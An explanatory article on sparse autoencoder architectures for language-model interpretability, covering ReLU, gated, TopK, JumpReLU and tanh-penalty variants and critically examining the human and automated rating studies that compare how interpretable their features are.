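# Human-rated interpretability differences between sparse autoencoder architectures

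## Sparse autoencoder architectures and what an interpretability rating measures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a *feature* and has a direction and an activation on each token of text. Researchers hope that a person can read the texts on which a feature is active and say what it stands for, such as the language of a passage or its sentiment.

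An SAE architecture consists of an activation function, which turns features on and off, and the training loss used with it. Since 2023, researchers have proposed new architectures based mostly on numerical measures of reconstruction. Some have then asked people or language models to rate how easy the resulting features are to understand, and most of these comparisons found small differences. Interpreting those differences requires knowing how the architectures work and what the ratings measure.

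### Why researchers decompose activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds one activation vector per token. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that many of the vector's coordinates, or neurons, are *polysemantic*, meaning they activate for a range of seemingly unrelated concepts. The simplest way to study the vector, one neuron at a time, works badly because the texts that activate a polysemantic neuron have no obvious common theme.

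One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer with n dimensions represents far more than n concepts, each as its own direction. That many directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another, but the interference stays small because only a few concepts are active on any one input. If the hypothesis is right, the natural units of study are directions that need not line up with any coordinate axis and are not known in advance. An SAE searches for these directions without labels. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add that the method does not depend on the hypothesis, because a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if the model did some of its computation in another form.

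### What an SAE computes

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number, the *pre-activation*, for each dictionary entry. An activation function σ turns the pre-activations into feature activations, none of them negative and most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results. In the notation that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use in *Jumping Ahead*, the paper that introduced the JumpReLU SAE:

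$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $d_i$ is the direction of feature i, and M is the size of the dictionary, which far exceeds the number of coordinates of x. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, x has 768 coordinates per token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) compared architectures on this model using dictionaries of 131,072 entries.

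Many papers call a dictionary entry a "latent". Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) prefer that word in *Gemma Scope* because it distinguishes the learned entry from the concept that the language model supposedly represents. The distinction matters for ratings because an SAE can learn an entry that matches no concept.

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to minimise a loss with two main terms:

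$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction is the *reconstruction error*. The function S is a sparsity penalty, and the coefficient λ sets the tradeoff between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. Some architectures add an auxiliary term, for instance to revive "dead" features that have stopped activating.

The standard measure of sparsity is *L0*, the average number of features active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. For a given architecture and dictionary size, a lower L0 usually means worse reconstruction. Researchers therefore compare architectures by training several SAEs of each kind at different sparsity levels and plotting reconstruction error against L0. They often also report how much worse the language model predicts text when $\hat{x}$ replaces x inside it.

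### Four activation rules

The original architecture is the ReLU SAE. Its activation function leaves positive pre-activations alone and sets negative ones to zero:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$$

Ideally the penalty would count active features, but a count changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. The ReLU SAE uses the L1 norm in its place, which is simply the sum of the feature activations. (Training also holds each direction at length one. Otherwise the SAE could escape the penalty by making activations tiny and directions long.)

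The L1 norm falls when fewer features are active, as intended, but also when active features are weaker. This causes *shrinkage*, a systematic underestimation of activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate it with an SAE that has a single feature, a target value of 1 and λ = 1. The loss is then (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 1/2, so the SAE outputs half the correct value even though it could have reconstructed the target perfectly. The lower activation does not increase sparsity, because the feature is still active.

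Trained SAEs show this kind of shrinkage. The same paper measures it with γ, which equals 1 when reconstructions have the right overall size and falls below 1 when they are too small. At one site in Google's Gemma-7B model, γ was 0.773 for a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 10.4 and 1.003 for a gated SAE with an L0 of 10.0. This pair is only an illustration, because some ReLU runs on that model gave erratic values, a few of them well above 1. The evidence is cleaner in a one-layer model, where γ fell further below 1 as λ rose.

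**Gated SAEs** were the response of that paper. The encoder of a ReLU SAE does two jobs at once: it detects which features are active and it estimates how strongly. Only detection needs a sparsity penalty. The gated encoder gives each job its own set of parameters (the formula leaves out a centring term):

$$f(x) = \mathbb{1}[W_{gate}\,x + b_{gate} > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}(W_{mag}\,x + b_{mag})$$

The bracket is 1 where the inequality holds and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The L1 penalty applies to the positive part of the gate's pre-activations, not to the magnitudes. Because no gradient passes through the on-off step, the loss also includes an auxiliary term that penalizes the error in reconstructing x from those same positive parts through a frozen copy of the decoder. This extra decoder pass increases the compute per training step by 50%.

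**TopK SAEs** address a more practical nuisance. With an L1 penalty the experimenter chooses λ and finds out afterwards what L0 it produced, which makes it awkward to compare two SAEs at equal sparsity. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, fixed the number directly:

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}))$$

TopK keeps the K largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues' code also applies a ReLU, and *Llama Scope* (2024) includes it in the formula, but it hardly matters because the K largest values are almost always positive. TopK needs no sparsity penalty in the loss, so it avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes. Gao and colleagues checked this by freezing the set of active features on each token and searching for the activation values that would have reconstructed x best. The values tended to rise in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. However,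 TopK assigns exactly K features to every token, however simple or complicated the text is, which Gao and colleagues call "likely suboptimal".

**JumpReLU SAEs** let the number vary again. Each feature has its own learned threshold θ, and the activation function is

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \ \text{ if } z > \theta, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The penalty is λ times the number of active features, rather than an L1 approximation. This brings back the training problem, because a small change in θ has no effect on a token unless the pre-activation is right at the threshold. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues observe that the *average* loss over many tokens changes smoothly with θ. They estimate its slope from the pre-activations within a narrow window around the threshold, a technique known as a straight-through estimator.

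Gated and JumpReLU SAEs are closer relatives than their formulas suggest. In practice the two halves of a gated encoder share their weights, with $w_{mag} = \rho\, w_{gate}$ for some positive number ρ per feature. The gate is open when $w_{gate}\cdot x + b_{gate} > 0$. Multiplying by ρ and then adding $b_{mag} - \rho\, b_{gate}$ to both sides turns the condition into

$$w_{mag}\cdot x + b_{mag} > b_{mag} - \rho\, b_{gate}$$

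The left side is the pre-activation of the magnitude half, and the right side is a constant. So the gate opens exactly when that pre-activation exceeds a fixed threshold, which is the JumpReLU rule. A gated SAE with shared weights is mathematically a JumpReLU SAE trained with a different loss. Later variants, including Matryoshka SAEs, mostly build on these four architectures.

### One token under each rule

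Suppose an SAE has five features, and on some token their pre-activations are (0.2, 0.9, 3.0, 1.4, −0.5).

| Rule | Feature activations | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (0.2, 0.9, 3.0, 1.4, 0) | 4 |
| ReLU, every bias lowered by 1 | (0, 0, 2.0, 0.4, 0) | 2 |
| TopK with K = 2 | (0, 0, 3.0, 1.4, 0) | 2 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 1, or the equivalent gated SAE | (0, 0, 3.0, 1.4, 0) | 2 |

If the 0.2 and the 0.9 are noise, caused by other directions that overlap with these features, the plain ReLU produces two false positives. Lowering the biases removes them but also cuts the real activations, from 3.0 to 2.0 and from 1.4 to 0.4. TopK and JumpReLU remove the noise and leave the real activations unchanged. If the next token's pre-activations are (0.3, 1.2, 2.5, 1.9, 0.1), TopK still keeps two features, but JumpReLU keeps three.

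With the weights held fixed, the rules differ only in how they treat weak activations. Anyone who judges a feature by the texts that activate it most will therefore see much the same texts under each rule, and a difference could appear only among the weaker examples. Gao and colleagues report that TopK has an advantage there, making randomly chosen activating examples more consistent in meaning because it sets small activations to zero.

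Each architecture also trains its own weights. In the gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how much that contributes by freezing the encoder and decoder directions of a trained ReLU SAE and learning only a new scale and shift for each feature's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the performance gap to a gated SAE, so they conclude that gated training finds better directions. Similarly, when Gao and colleagues corrected the activation values of their ReLU SAEs, they closed only part of the gap to TopK.

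A further test in the gated paper limits how much one should read into this. The researchers discarded the encoders and used an optimisation algorithm to choose the activations for each dictionary. The best gated SAE then did only slightly better than the best ReLU SAE, so its advantage seems to come more from deciding when features are active than from the dictionary of directions. The test doesn't measure how readable the dictionary entries are, which can differ even between dictionaries that reconstruct equally well.

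### Why a better trade-off does not settle the matter

The newer architectures improved the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction error, sometimes by a lot. At many sites, gated SAEs needed half the L0 of ReLU SAEs for comparable fidelity. These gains could also mean progress in interpretability, because a sparse description of an activation has fewer parts to understand and a faithful one leaves less out.

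Gao and colleagues give a short argument against the inference. If a dictionary had unlimited size and K = 1, training could place directions so densely that every activation vector had an entry almost identical to it. L0 would be 1 and the reconstruction error practically zero, which no real SAE can match, but the dictionary would be a list of individual vectors. Each entry would be active on a tiny, arbitrary set of tokens and would capture no regularity that those tokens share. They call such an autoencoder "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

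Nobody trains an SAE like that, but the example shows that the loss contains no term for meaning. Milder versions of the problem occur in practice. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which SAEs did well on both reconstruction error and sparsity but still had features that were polysemantic, unstable or irrelevant. The paper classes both measures as proxy metrics, which reflect how the optimisation went.

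Other measures of quality also don't consistently improve as SAEs become sparser. Gao and colleagues found that with more features active per token, simple patterns of words explained the features less well. Over much of the same range, however, the SAEs contained better features for known concepts such as sentiment, and switching off one feature had narrower effects on the model's output. An architecture that achieves a lower L0 at the same error is therefore better in one respect, but it is far from obvious that its features are easier to understand. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that there was no consensus on a reliable metric for the quality of an SAE or its features, which is why researchers had people examine the features.

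### How a person rates a feature

In a human rating study, the organisers draw features at random from each SAE. For each feature, a rater sees example texts with the tokens on which the feature is active highlighted, and usually some summary statistics. The rater tries to write an explanation of the feature and then rates its interpretability. In the gated and JumpReLU papers, raters answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No", and the gated paper converts these answers to 2, 1 and 0 so that they can be averaged. Other studies use a scale from 1 to 5.

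The rating is *blinded* when the rater does not know which SAE the feature came from. Blinding matters a lot here because the raters tend to be specialists and may be colleagues of the people who invented one of the architectures. Shuffling the features helps hide their origin, and it also keeps a rater's growing experience or fatigue from favouring whichever architecture comes first.

Studies that offer raters the same three answers can still ask different questions. Raters in the gated study decided whether some explanation fitted the feature's behaviour, "in particular for its highest activating examples". Raters in the JumpReLU study saw examples from the full range of activation strengths and decided whether the feature was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it stood for one thing. Given how the activation rules work, the JumpReLU study's design was more likely to expose a difference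 between architectures. A rater who looks mainly at the strongest activations can answer "Yes" for a feature that has a clear meaning there but not at weaker activations.

A rater judges whether one explanation fits the examples shown. It is much harder to see whether the explanation is too broad, because the rater is not judging texts where the feature is inactive. For example, a feature that is active only at the end of "don't stop" looks consistent to a rater who explains it as "the word stop". Each rating also covers only one feature, so it cannot show whether the dictionary has missed important concepts. Even a feature that is easy to interpret may be of little use. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge in the JumpReLU paper that it is unclear how well human or automated ratings track the properties that make SAEs useful for later work, such as tracing a computation through the model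 or controlling its behaviour.

### Automated scores

People are too slow to rate every feature in a dictionary with tens of thousands or millions of entries, so automated scoring uses language models instead. One model, the explainer, reads examples on which a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. Another model, the scorer, is given only the description and some text, and predicts how the feature behaves on that text. More accurate predictions give the feature a higher score. OpenAI researchers proposed this approach for single neurons in 2023, and others soon applied it to SAEs. Comparisons of architectures often use four such scores, and van der Ben and colleagues define all of them.

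In *simulation*, the scorer predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In one protocol, reproduced in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the experimenters measure the feature on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and rescale its activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 explains the feature from five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations. GPT-3.5 then predicts the activations on five other highly activating fragments and five random ones.

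*Detection* is coarser. The scorer reads whole sequences and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. Van der Ben and colleagues report the result as an area under the curve (AUC), which runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance. SAEBench, a widely used suite of SAE tests, has a close variant. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score for this variant as the share of held-out sequences on which the judge's prediction is correct.

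*Fuzzing* is detection at the level of tokens. The scorer sees a sequence with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. A feature with a vague description can pass detection, because the scorer can guess from the topic of the passage, but still fail fuzzing.

For *purity*, the scorer grades natural text samples 0, 1 or 2 against the description rather than predicting activations. The score is an average precision, which is high when the feature activates most strongly on samples that express the concept and only weakly or not at all on others.

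The scores fail to detect some of the same problems that human raters miss. Gao and colleagues criticise the original simulation score because it depends disproportionately on *recall*, which is how well the explanation covers the cases where the feature is active. It depends much less on *precision*, the share of cases covered by the explanation where the feature is active. For example, an explanation of the "don't stop" feature earned a high score even though it predicted activity on every "stop". They expect this problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, where features are more specific.

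The choice of examples also matters, for the same reason as with people. If the explainer is shown only the strongest activations, its description may not cover the weak range, where the activation rules differ. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compares SAEs with dictionaries that predict a component's output from its input. It avoids this problem by showing the explainer 40 examples, four from each of ten bands of activation strength. Van der Ben and colleagues use a version of detection in which the scorer has to tell the *top* activating sequences from random ones, so a rule that only removes weak activations would leave the score almost unchanged.

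An automated score is also narrower than a human rating because it tests only the explanation that the explainer wrote, whereas a human rater judges whether a good explanation exists. A low score can mean that the feature has no coherent meaning, that the explainer described it badly, or that the scorer failed to apply a good description.

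## The first ratings and the tanh penalty, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic ran the first of these human ratings, comparing SAE features with a model's neurons, and found a difference that covered most of the rating scale. This gives a reference point for the much smaller differences that later studies found between SAE architectures. A few months later, the same team tried a tanh sparsity penalty and dropped it because the features were hard to understand, but eventually adopted it.

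### Features against neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer language model with 512 neurons in its multi-layer perceptron (MLP). They trained ReLU SAEs on the activations of these neurons and focused on one SAE with 4,096 features. They left out 168 features that never activated in 100 million examples and 292 that activated on fewer than one example in a million.

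Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, was the only rater, and he scored a random set of features and neurons blind. He had also written the rubric with his colleague Nick Turner. The team divided each feature's range of activations into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them, whereas earlier work had relied on the strongest activations. Jermyn interpreted each feature as a whole, then scored intervals separately against that interpretation. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, an average of about 2.5 each.

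The score is the sum of five ratings:

| What the rater judges | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the highlighted tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the next tokens that the feature makes more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether the next-token effects that don't fit differ clearly in size from those that do | 0 or 1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

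The maximum is 14, because full marks for the next-token effects leave no misfits to rate under the fourth item. The team considered a feature "quite interpretable" above about 8, a cutoff they called very subjective. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it.

The study has weaknesses. Jermyn rated his own team's method, and the blinding may have been imperfect because features and neurons behave differently. In the random texts the team used for automated scoring, an average of 88% of a feature's activations were zero, compared with 54% of a neuron's, and a specialist could plausibly guess the source from that difference. Intervals from the same feature also share an interpretation, so the 412 scores provide less information than 412 independent scores would.

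These problems seem unlikely to explain a difference of 12 points out of 14, though, and other evidence also favors features. When Claude used descriptions of features and neurons to predict which tokens each would make more likely, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates* noted that human raters in a separate study by Marks, Rager and colleagues also found SAE features significantly more interpretable than neurons.

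Bricken and colleagues found that strong activations matched the interpretations better than weak ones. They suggested that a learned direction might be at a slight angle to the ideal one, which would make the feature behave inconsistently at low activations. The later architectures differ at these low activations.

The team then trained an SAE on a model with no learned structure, which they made by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in the trained model. Human raters scored the real model's features higher, but the shuffled model's features had the higher median automated score for predicting activations. Many of the shuffled model's features activated only on one particular token, which makes a feature trivial to describe and predict.

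The human ratings showed the opposite, partly because of the rubric. A shuffled model has meaningless next-token effects, so its features score zero on those items. But a single-token feature with full marks on the other items would still score 11, well above the team's cutoff of 8. A rater can therefore find a feature easy to understand even when it reflects only the text, not anything the model has learned.

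### A penalty that levels off

The ReLU SAEs in that study suffered from shrinkage. Jermyn, Templeton and two colleagues described an attempted cure in the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal notes that the team asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. They replaced the L1 penalty on each activation x with

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bx)$$

The function tanh rises in step with its input near zero and then levels off at 1. For a weak activation the new penalty is therefore about Ax, the same as an L1 penalty with λ = A. For a strong activation it stays at about A/B however large x becomes. Its slope, which determines how hard training pushes the activation down, is

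$$A\,(1 - \tanh^2(Bx))$$

The slope of the tanh penalty equals A at zero and quickly falls towards zero as the activation grows. The penalty therefore pushes hardest on weak activations and barely shrinks strong ones.

In the earlier one-feature example, an L1 penalty with λ = 1 halved an activation that should have been 1. With the tanh penalty, A = 1 and B = 4, the loss becomes (1 − f)² + ¼ tanh(4f), which is lowest at about f = 0.999, so the activation barely shrinks. Because every clearly active feature now adds about the same amount to the penalty, the total is roughly proportional to the number of active features, which the JumpReLU penalty later used directly.

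SAEs with the tanh penalty had a better trade-off, often by a wide margin, between the usual measures: L0 and the share of the model's predictive performance that remains after substituting $\hat{x}$. However, their features were "much harder to interpret".

The researchers didn't say how many raters or features this judgment was based on, provided no rubric or scores, and didn't mention blinding. They seem to have looked through the features knowing which penalty had produced them. This is weaker evidence than Jermyn's ratings from the year before, which at least had a written procedure.

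They did, however, trace the problem to high-frequency features. The tanh SAEs had many more of these than the L1 SAEs, and the most frequent ones activated on over 10% of tokens. A rating study might have missed this. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind later argued that averaging interpretability over uniformly sampled features can mislead, because it doesn't penalize an SAE for frequent features that make little sense.

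It remained unclear why tanh had this effect. One theory was that L1 is useful precisely because it penalizes strong activations. In the example above, an activation of 5 receives a penalty of 5 under L1 but only about 0.25 under tanh, so tanh penalizes a feature that is often and strongly active much less. If that were the whole explanation, a large enough tanh penalty should have eliminated the frequent features, but it did not. The researchers varied A and B over a wide range and tried several small changes to the architecture, without success, then put the idea aside.

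Features that activate often can still be interpretable. The LessWrong post *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity* describes SAEs for GPT-2 small with the penalty a/(a + ε), where a is the activation and ε a small constant. Like tanh, this penalty levels off as the activation grows. One of these SAEs had seven features that were active on more than 20% of tokens, while an L1 SAE used for comparison had none. On a quick inspection, the author found the seven features reasonably interpretable. Several seemed to track a token's position in the text, and another activated on short prepositions. The author later conceded that some of the frequent features were probably polysemantic to some degree.

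### The verdict reversed

In June 2024, Anthropic's team was testing gated and TopK SAEs, partly with a small blind rating test, and found very frequent features in them, as it had with the tanh penalty. In a TopK SAE with K = 20 and about 256,000 features, the most frequent features did not seem to be a problem. With K = 100, dozens of features activated on more than one token in ten, and most of those looked uninterpretable.

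Anthropic concluded that such features commonly appear when a method reduces shrinkage and that they do harm mainly at high L0. It added that the earlier tanh result "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least for large and very sparse dictionaries. The team argued this by analogy and reported no new tanh SAE to support it. The verdict on tanh may therefore have depended on how sparse the SAEs were, a possibility the February note had left open.

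Two months later, the team reported direct evidence in the August 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. It had again trained SAEs with a tanh penalty, as one of six variants it compared mainly with automated scores, and it no longer saw the uninterpretable frequent features. Tanh SAEs had about as many frequent features as the other variants, and those features were about as interpretable. The team's best guess was that its revised training recipe had made the difference, but it had not run ablations, which undo changes one at a time to show which ones matter.

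The August finding has the same weakness as the February one, because the team didn't explain how it had judged the frequent features. The comparison had also changed, from an L1 SAE in February to "other SAE variants" in August. Several of these variants were designed to reduce shrinkage, and according to the June account, such designs tend to produce frequent features of their own. Tanh could therefore have looked more normal partly because of what it was compared with, but that can't be the whole explanation if, as the team wrote, the original problem had gone.

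Anthropic's later choices suggest that the team trusted the new verdict. The training recipe in the January 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* combines the JumpReLU activation function with a tanh penalty. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used the same combination for cross-layer transcoders, sparse dictionaries whose features read from one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features. JumpReLU's thresholds make this a different architecture from the SAEs of February 2024, so its adoption shows that the penalty itself was no obstacle, but not that the original design was sound.

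### Architecture or training recipe

The recipe the team credited dates from April 2024. Anthropic had stopped fixing the length of each feature's direction at one and instead multiplied the feature's activation by that length in the sparsity penalty. It believed this was the most important change. Each SAE now started with an encoder that mirrored its decoder, and λ rose from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training. The team also dropped its procedure for restarting dead features, because fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training. It had not tested every change separately, and it had aimed only to lower the loss, without addressing whether that made the features more useful. If the August guess is right, tanh features became more readable as a side effect of these changes.

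Training both architectures with the same recipe is the usual remedy for a confound like this. It is necessary, but the tanh episode suggests that it isn't enough. Even if the team trained its L1 and tanh SAEs in the same way in February, the result failed to hold under the next recipe. The team had developed its methods on L1 SAEs, so the shared recipe may have suited L1 better.

Separating the effects of the penalty and the training recipe would require at least four SAEs for the same model, one for each pairing of L1 or tanh with the old or new recipe, and blind ratings on a single scale. If tanh features were worse only under the old recipe, the cause would be the combination of tanh and that recipe. Anthropic's notes cover versions of all four cases, but the judgments were informal and made months apart.

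Other results from the same months were just as sensitive to the setup. One of the team's techniques, "ghost grads", gives dead features an extra training signal to revive them. In February 2024 the researchers discovered that a bug had applied it to every feature at the start of training, which lowered the training loss. In the March issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), they reported that after other changes and bug fixes, several of their earlier improvements, including ghost grads, no longer made a meaningful difference.

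Even L0 depends on more than the architecture. In some of the team's runs, training for twice as long with half as many features changed the reconstruction error and the L1 norm by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. Researchers who trained two architectures for different lengths of time could easily mistake a gap of that size for an architectural improvement.

The LessWrong experiment is a rare case in which someone examined the components separately. It added a second term to the loss to discourage features from becoming too rare, and one resulting SAE had a 6% lower L0 and a 30% lower reconstruction error than the L1 reference. A commenter asked whether the improvement came from the new penalty or from having fewer dead features.

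The improvement came from both the tanh penalty and the second term. With the tanh penalty alone, half or more of the features often died and the error was several times higher, much as with L1 alone. With the second term and an ordinary L1 penalty, the error was similar to that of the full method, but L0 was about twice as high. The tanh penalty helped only when something else kept the features alive. If anyone had rated the full method's features against those of the L1 reference, the ratings would have reflected both changes at once, even with blinded raters.

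## Gated against ReLU autoencoders, April 2024

Two months after Anthropic's informal note on the tanh penalty, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared gated and ReLU SAEs using blinded raters, fixed answers and a statistical test. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. They concluded that gated features are "at least comparable" in interpretability, which fits the results better than their other phrase, "similarly interpretable".

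### The features and the raters

The study covered Pythia-2.8B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, and Google's Gemma-7B. The team had trained SAEs at three sites in each model: the outputs of the MLP layers, the outputs of the attention layers (which move information between tokens) and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The study used five layers of Pythia and four of Gemma, which gave 15 and 12 combinations of site and layer.

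For Pythia, five raters each judged one gated and one ReLU feature at every combination, for a total of 150 features. For Gemma, six raters did the same and a seventh judged twice as many features, for a total of 192. According to the conference version of *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, every rater was an author or a colleague with experience of interpreting SAE features.

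The raters saw the features in random order, without the name of the SAE, the site or the layer. However, a debugging problem meant that the features from Gemma's attention SAEs came in a separate batch, so the raters knew the site for those. They still didn't know which features were gated, so this could hardly have favoured either architecture.

For each feature, a dashboard showed a histogram of activations, the next tokens that the feature made more or less likely, and text samples with activations ranging from the strongest to zero. The rater answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the feature was interpretable, giving particular weight to the samples with the strongest activations. That emphasis probably hid part of any advantage gated SAEs have.

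A toy model in the paper's appendix shows where such an advantage might lie. In this model, a concept is present on half of all tokens. The feature's pre-activation is around 2 when the concept is present (standard deviation 0.5). When the concept is absent, interference from other features spreads the pre-activation around 0 (standard deviation 1). An SAE that treats everything above 0 as active will be wrong on half of the tokens without the concept, so a third of its activating examples are spurious. A threshold of 1 reduces that to about one in seven, and nearly all the examples it removes are weak. The team had not tested this model on real SAEs and warned that it could be "totally off".

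### From answers to a p-value

The team paired each gated rating with a ReLU rating from the same model, site, layer and rater, which gave 75 pairs for Pythia and 96 for Gemma. A strict rater, or a layer whose features are hard to interpret, lowers both ratings in a pair, so the effect cancels out of the difference between them.

Each pair contains ratings of two different features, one drawn at random from each dictionary. One feature might respond to French text and the other to closing brackets. Pairing can reduce noise in a medical trial when the same patient tries both drugs, but here the variation between features remains in the data. The team could have reduced this noise by pairing features with nearly the same direction, but the study would then have covered only features that both architectures find.

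With "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, each pair has a difference between −2 and 2, positive when the gated feature scored higher. The team tested these differences with a one-sided Wilcoxon-Pratt signed-rank test. Four invented pairs show how it works:

| Pair | ReLU feature | Gated feature | Difference | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes (2) | Yes (2) | 0 | 1, then dropped |
| B | Maybe (1) | Yes (2) | +1 | 2.5 |
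| C | Yes (2) | Maybe (1) | −1 | 2.5 |
| D | No (0) | Yes (2) | +2 | 4 |

The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs. Pair A is tied, so its difference of zero takes rank 1, which is then left out of the sums. The differences for B and C are equally large, so each gets a rank of 2.5, the average of ranks 2 and 3. The positive ranks add up to 6.5 and the negative ones to 2.5.

If the architectures did not differ, each of the three remaining differences would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The positive ranks sum to 6.5 or more in three of the eight possible combinations of signs, so p = 3/8 = .375. The ordinary Wilcoxon test discards ties before ranking, which would give B, C and D the ranks 1.5, 1.5 and 3. Pair D would then count twice as much as pair B, compared with 1.6 times as much in Pratt's version. The more ties there are, the closer Pratt's version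 comes to a simple count of wins and losses.

Neither version counts ties as evidence that the architectures are equal. If 100 tied pairs joined the four above, the mean difference would drop from 0.5 to about 0.02, but p would still be .375. Ties are also easy to produce because there are only three possible answers, so two "Yes" features tie even if one is much clearer than the other. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore also give contingency tables, which show how often each combination of ReLU and gated answers occurred. Ties lie on the diagonal.

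Because the p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference, the team also calculated a bootstrap interval. A computer draws a new sample from the real pairs, putting each one back after drawing it, and averages the differences. After many repetitions, the middle 90% of the averages forms the interval. (The BCa variant that the team used also adjusts the ends for bias and skew.)

### A small difference, mostly at one site

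| Ratings | Pairs | Mean difference | 90% interval | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 171 | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | .060 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 75 | – | −0.07 to 0.33 | .15 |
| Gemma-7B | 96 | – | −0.04 to 0.29 | .13 |
| MLP outputs | 57 | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | .003 |
| Attention outputs | 57 | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | .47 |
| Residual stream | 57 | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | .59 |

A mean difference of 0.13 would result if gated features scored one step higher in 13 of every 100 pairs and tied in the rest. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues gave the interval for the increase as "0%-13%" when they announced the paper on the Alignment Forum. These percentages are the interval from 0 to 0.26 divided by the length of the scale, and they don't mean that up to 13% more of the features were interpretable.

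The result was similar in both models. A separate test for whether the gated advantage differed between them gave p = .95.

The one-sided test can detect only an advantage for gated SAEs. That is reasonable if the team chose the direction in advance, as the April version suggests. But in the conference version, Rajamanoharan and colleagues write that they tested this hypothesis because their estimate was positive. If they chose the direction based on the data, the p-value should be about twice as large, or .12.

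Essentially all of the overall advantage comes from MLP outputs, because each site contributed the same number of pairs and the attention and residual-stream differences nearly cancel out. The advantage also varied between sites in a Friedman test, which compares several matched groups by rank (p = .047).

The MLP result would still be significant after correcting for the three sites tested, which raises its p-value from .003 to .009. But it is one of 19 tests in the appendix, and the argument for gated SAEs gives no reason to expect them to help with MLP outputs in particular. Some of the difference may also come from bad training runs. At layer 27 of Gemma-7B, every ReLU SAE trained on MLP outputs had fewer than 2% of its features alive, compared with 3.5% to 6.1% in the gated ones. These runs can't explain the whole difference, because only eight of the 57 MLP pairs came from that layer,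 and even a difference of 2 in all eight would add only 0.28 to the average.

In Gemma, ratings differed between layers (p = .003), but there was no sign that the gated advantage did (p = .64). In Pythia, there was some evidence that the gated advantage differed between layers (p = .05), but none that the ratings did (p = .57). Some raters also seem to have been more generous than others (p = .01 across both models), although they had not all seen the same mix of Pythia and Gemma features. The team took this as a sign that the labels were still partly subjective. It also supports comparing ratings only within the same rater.

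### "Not significant" and "equal"

A p-value of .060 means that if gated features were no better than ReLU features, a result at least this favourable to gated features would occur about 6% of the time. It is not the probability that the architectures are equal. Missing the usual cutoff of .05 doesn't show that they are equal either, because a study with only ten features would almost certainly miss it whatever the true difference. If the true difference is 0.13, researchers would need more than twice as many pairs to have a good chance of detecting it.

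The interval is more informative because it shows which differences fit the data. Medical researchers testing whether a cheaper drug is no worse than the standard one decide how large a loss they would tolerate, then check whether the interval excludes anything larger. Here the lower end is 0, so even a loss of 0.1 points lies outside the interval. The ratings are therefore evidence against gated features being much worse, and "at least comparable" is a fair summary of the overall result.

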